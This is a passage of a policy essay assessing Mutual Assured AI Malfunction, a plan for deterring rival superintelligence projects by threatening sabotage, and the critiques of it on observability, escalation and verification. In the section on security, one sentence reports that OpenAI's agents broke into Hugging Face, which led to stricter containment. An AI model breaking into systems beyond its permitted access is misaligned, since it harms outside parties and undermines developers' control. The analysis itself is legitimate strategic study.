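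Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised the plan in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, calling such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered them and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), which Schmidt and Wang did not sign. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. Current law gives that claim little support. They accept that most people don't yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but they expect norms to change and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

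### Whether a rival could see the line being crossed

A state that threatens to sabotage dangerous AI projects must be able to recognise them. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that the United States or China could do so reliably. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because it needed much less hardware than its American competitors. A breakthrough could happen in any of a dozen or more laboratories, and faster than spies could report it. A state that feared sabotage would also have strong reason to understate its progress.

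A government might see its rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack a harmless project, or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until too late. Arnold worries that fear would push governments towards attacking, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a rival's dominance would harm a state by an amount *D*, an attack and the retaliation for it would harm the state by *C*, and the attack would certainly work. The state gains on average by attacking whenever the probability of a real threat exceeds *C*/*D*. If dominance looks ten times as bad as the consequences of an attack, the threshold is only 10%, and nine out of ten attacks launched at that threshold would hit projects that posed no such threat. If sabotage worked only half the time, the threshold would rise to 20%, so a rational state with unreliable weapons would be a little slower to attack.

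Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They draw a line at a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human involvement, but deny that deterrence needs an exact line. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test where that threshold lies. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that AI systems designing their successors might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years.

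The point about ambiguity holds best for events that everyone notices, such as a national blackout. AI research is being automated gradually. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering. CNAS (2026) warns that the arrival of human-level general AI may turn out to be "neither discrete nor observable". Delaney adds that the leading state could advance in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. The phrase "fully autonomous" is useful to negotiators, but a foreign intelligence agency would struggle to tell a laboratory that had automated 90% of its research from one that had automated all of it.

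### How much delay sabotage would buy

The RAND critics also questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. They argued that a state's loss is "essentially the same" whether it halts its AI programme or a rival destroys it. If so, a government would do better to carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. For the threat to work, an attack must harm the target more than stopping would, or stopping must bring a reward, such as a matching halt by the rival.

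Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research. It might choose safer methods if rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones, and if it pressed on regardless, everyone would know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would press on in the face of such a response. Most of these benefits would slow or steer a project, and none would halt it.

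Even a long delay would be difficult to achieve. A training run can usually resume from a checkpoint within about an hour, so reaching Delaney's six months would take more than 4,000 typical interruptions, or 13 outages of two weeks each. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that even states with leading cyber forces have rarely caused severe, targeted damage through cyberattacks, including in wartime. Sulmeyer expects AI to make such operations more effective, which could change this.

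A six-month delay could still matter a great deal. Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, so the delay would nearly close the gap. A trailing state might consider that well worthwhile, even if the American run eventually finished.

A state that tried this would probably have to keep repeating the effort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any such deterrence to be temporary, because chips and algorithms keep improving. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

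### Better security and the pull towards physical attack

As AI projects become more important, governments will protect them better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that covert sabotage could become impractical, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. A state might then risk nuclear war by firing at a data centre where it wrongly believed its rival was training its most advanced model.

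Security that stops only some rivals could still lead to preventive war, because a weaker state that could neither sabotage the leader nor catch up might see few other ways to survive. Hendrycks and Khoja share this worry and suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting rivals' projects or stealing their models.

They answer that states should agree not to harden AI projects to that extent. A state that did so anyway would lose time and money, and would reveal what it was planning. This is one of the weaker parts of the reply, because developers have ordinary reasons to improve security. OpenAI imposed stricter controls to contain its models after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and some controls of that kind would also block saboteurs. A rival that treated such precautions as proof of hostile intent would be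 punishing a developer for acting responsibly.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Under mutual assured destruction, each side can still retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither has reason to attack first. MAIM differs because the sabotage comes before the rival has the feared system. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney criticise the parallel, doubting that states could count on retaliation in the same way or be sure who had attacked them.

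Hendrycks and Khoja call the comparison a teaching aid and say critics are applying the wrong standard. They argue that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because a state disrupts a rival's project when the project becomes threatening, whether or not that state has been attacked. They also argue that the target doesn't need to know who sabotaged it, since the risk of sabotage alone makes the project less attractive. They prefer to compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

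They are right about the logic, but the new analogy is much less reassuring than the original. Nuclear deterrence has succeeded because nobody has used the weapons. In Iran's case, covert sabotage was followed by bombing in June 2025, which is the kind of escalation MAIM is meant to prevent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which suggests that a regime of threatened sabotage "may be a default", cites two other precedents. One is the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, during a world war. The other is American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme, but North Korea has nuclear weapons anyway.

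MAIM also depends on what leaders believe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the threat restrains a government only if it thinks its rivals see advanced AI as extremely dangerous or decisive, and would act on that view. But *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study quoted in the newsletter Import AI, found that attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the first mover will keep its lead. Persuading governments to take superintelligence seriously could therefore make the threats credible but also make war more likely.

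### What the models and games suggest

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published in 2026, simulates the rivalry between the United States and China mathematically, with no human players. In the simplest version, each country makes a single choice. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. The paper then adds "wonder weapons" from AI breakthroughs, repeated rounds, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry more competitive and less stable.

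The basic game is a prisoner's dilemma, shown in the middle column below with standard textbook payoffs rather than figures from RAND. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the payoffs of an AI race to look more like those in the right column.

| What the two states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 5 each |
| One races or sabotages alone | 5 for that state, 0 for the other | 3 for that state, 0 for the other |
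| Both race or sabotage | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by sabotaging its rival, whether or not the rival does the same. Repeating the game often encourages cooperation, because players can punish a betrayal in later rounds. With these payoffs, if each state would respond to one betrayal by never cooperating again, cooperation is worthwhile as long as there is at least an even chance of another round. A decisive lead in AI could end the game, so the chance of another round would shrink as either side neared such a lead. This may be partly why repetition doesn't sustain cooperation in RAND's model.

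With the payoffs on the right, a state does best to hold back if the other state does too. If *p* is the probability that the other state will hold back, holding back is worth 5*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so a state should hold back when *p* is above one-third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose these numbers to illustrate their argument, and nobody has measured the real ones. The disagreement is about whether winning alone is better than both states holding back. A leader who expects to control superintelligence will probably prefer to win alone and may need to be deterred, while one who expects the winner to lose control of it mainly needs assurance that the other side will hold back too.

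In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, teams represent governments and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that government teams that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. This is weak evidence of what a real government would do, because players risk nothing by attacking, but it does show that the idea occurs to people without much prompting.

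### Secrecy against verification

Covert sabotage is attractive because a government that can't prove who attacked it may find it easier to avoid an open confrontation. But secrecy also makes it harder for the target to recognize the sabotage as a warning. Large training runs stop so often without sabotage that a target might blame its own hardware, as managers at Natanz blamed bad parts.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter a rival without anyone knowing who was responsible, and that early attacks can show a rival it has crossed a line. These two uses don't fit together well. An anonymous attack might discourage an ambitious project by making it less reliable, but it's a poor way to communicate a line, because the target can't ask an unknown attacker what the objection was or offer to stop in return for something.

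The attacker couldn't be sure of the result either, since the target could exaggerate the damage while secretly restarting elsewhere. An attacker in doubt might strike again or escalate.

Sabotage could also make the target distrust its own model. Delaney notes that if China tampered with an American training run, or only claimed to have done so, the United States might be unwilling to use the resulting AI for sensitive work. That would be a success for an attacker that feared its rival's military dominance. An attacker that feared humans losing control of AI should be less pleased, because it might have left its rival with a powerful model that behaves in ways nobody understands. The developer could go back to an older checkpoint, but it would first need to be confident that the checkpoint was sound, so the delay could be much longer than the restart itself.

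A hidden intrusion can also leave the victim overestimating its own strength. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

Open verification would solve many of these problems. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, which could eventually supplement spying and sabotage as the basis of deterrence. They argue that states won't hurry to accept such checks without a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage would give them.

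The threat of sabotage might help rivals agree to inspections, but it could just as easily hinder agreement. A government that had recently suffered an attack would be reluctant to admit the suspected attacker's inspectors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence and cooperation could complement each other, but concede that too much hostility would undermine cooperation. Inspections can also expose commercial and military secrets, and Arnold sees only a fine line between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing the means to match it. Under MAIM, whatever inspectors learned about a data centre might also help their government sabotage it later.

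Even perfect verification might fail once one side gets close to human-level general AI. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), verification keeps both sides calm until that point. Then the side that is behind can see that it is about to lose everything, and may deploy an unsafe system of its own first. This result assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. The paper proposes pairing verification with an agreement to share the gains, so that coming second is bearable. A jointly controlled off-switch would instead give both governments an open way to stop each other's runs.

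### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Some RAND researchers would rather reduce the fear that makes sabotage tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A state that could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it, and its advice on protection is nearly the opposite of MAIM's.

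Restraint can also be in the leader's own interest. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that a preventive war with a near-equal would probably harm the United States so much that keeping the ability to dominate its rivals isn't worth the risk. But a promise of restraint is hard to make believable. Delaney suggests that the United States could add a ban on helping to overthrow foreign governments to its models' governing rules, but doubts that it would limit itself that much.

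AI was among the subjects the US and Chinese governments discussed during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). Both MAIM and its alternatives depend on such talks, because a threat or a promise does little good if the other side misunderstands it.

### Judged on the five tests

A threat could in principle stop a run as soon as the rival's leaders gave the order, but only if they already believed the threat, and making it credible could take years. Without inspections, the threatening state couldn't tell whether the rival had stopped its work or hidden it. The threatening state could withdraw the threat at any time and the run could resume intact, although the rival would probably keep its new defences and its suspicions. A threat does no direct collateral harm, but it carries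 a serious risk of escalation because each side might decide to strike first.

Covert sabotage would need long preparation, and neither side could easily confirm the result. The attacker couldn't undo the sabotage. The run might recover from a checkpoint, but the developer could distrust its models long after that. Collateral harm would depend on what else the data centre was doing. The risk of escalation would be high between nuclear powers. It would be higher still if better security left physical attack, which is not a nonkinetic option, as the only way to carry out the threat.
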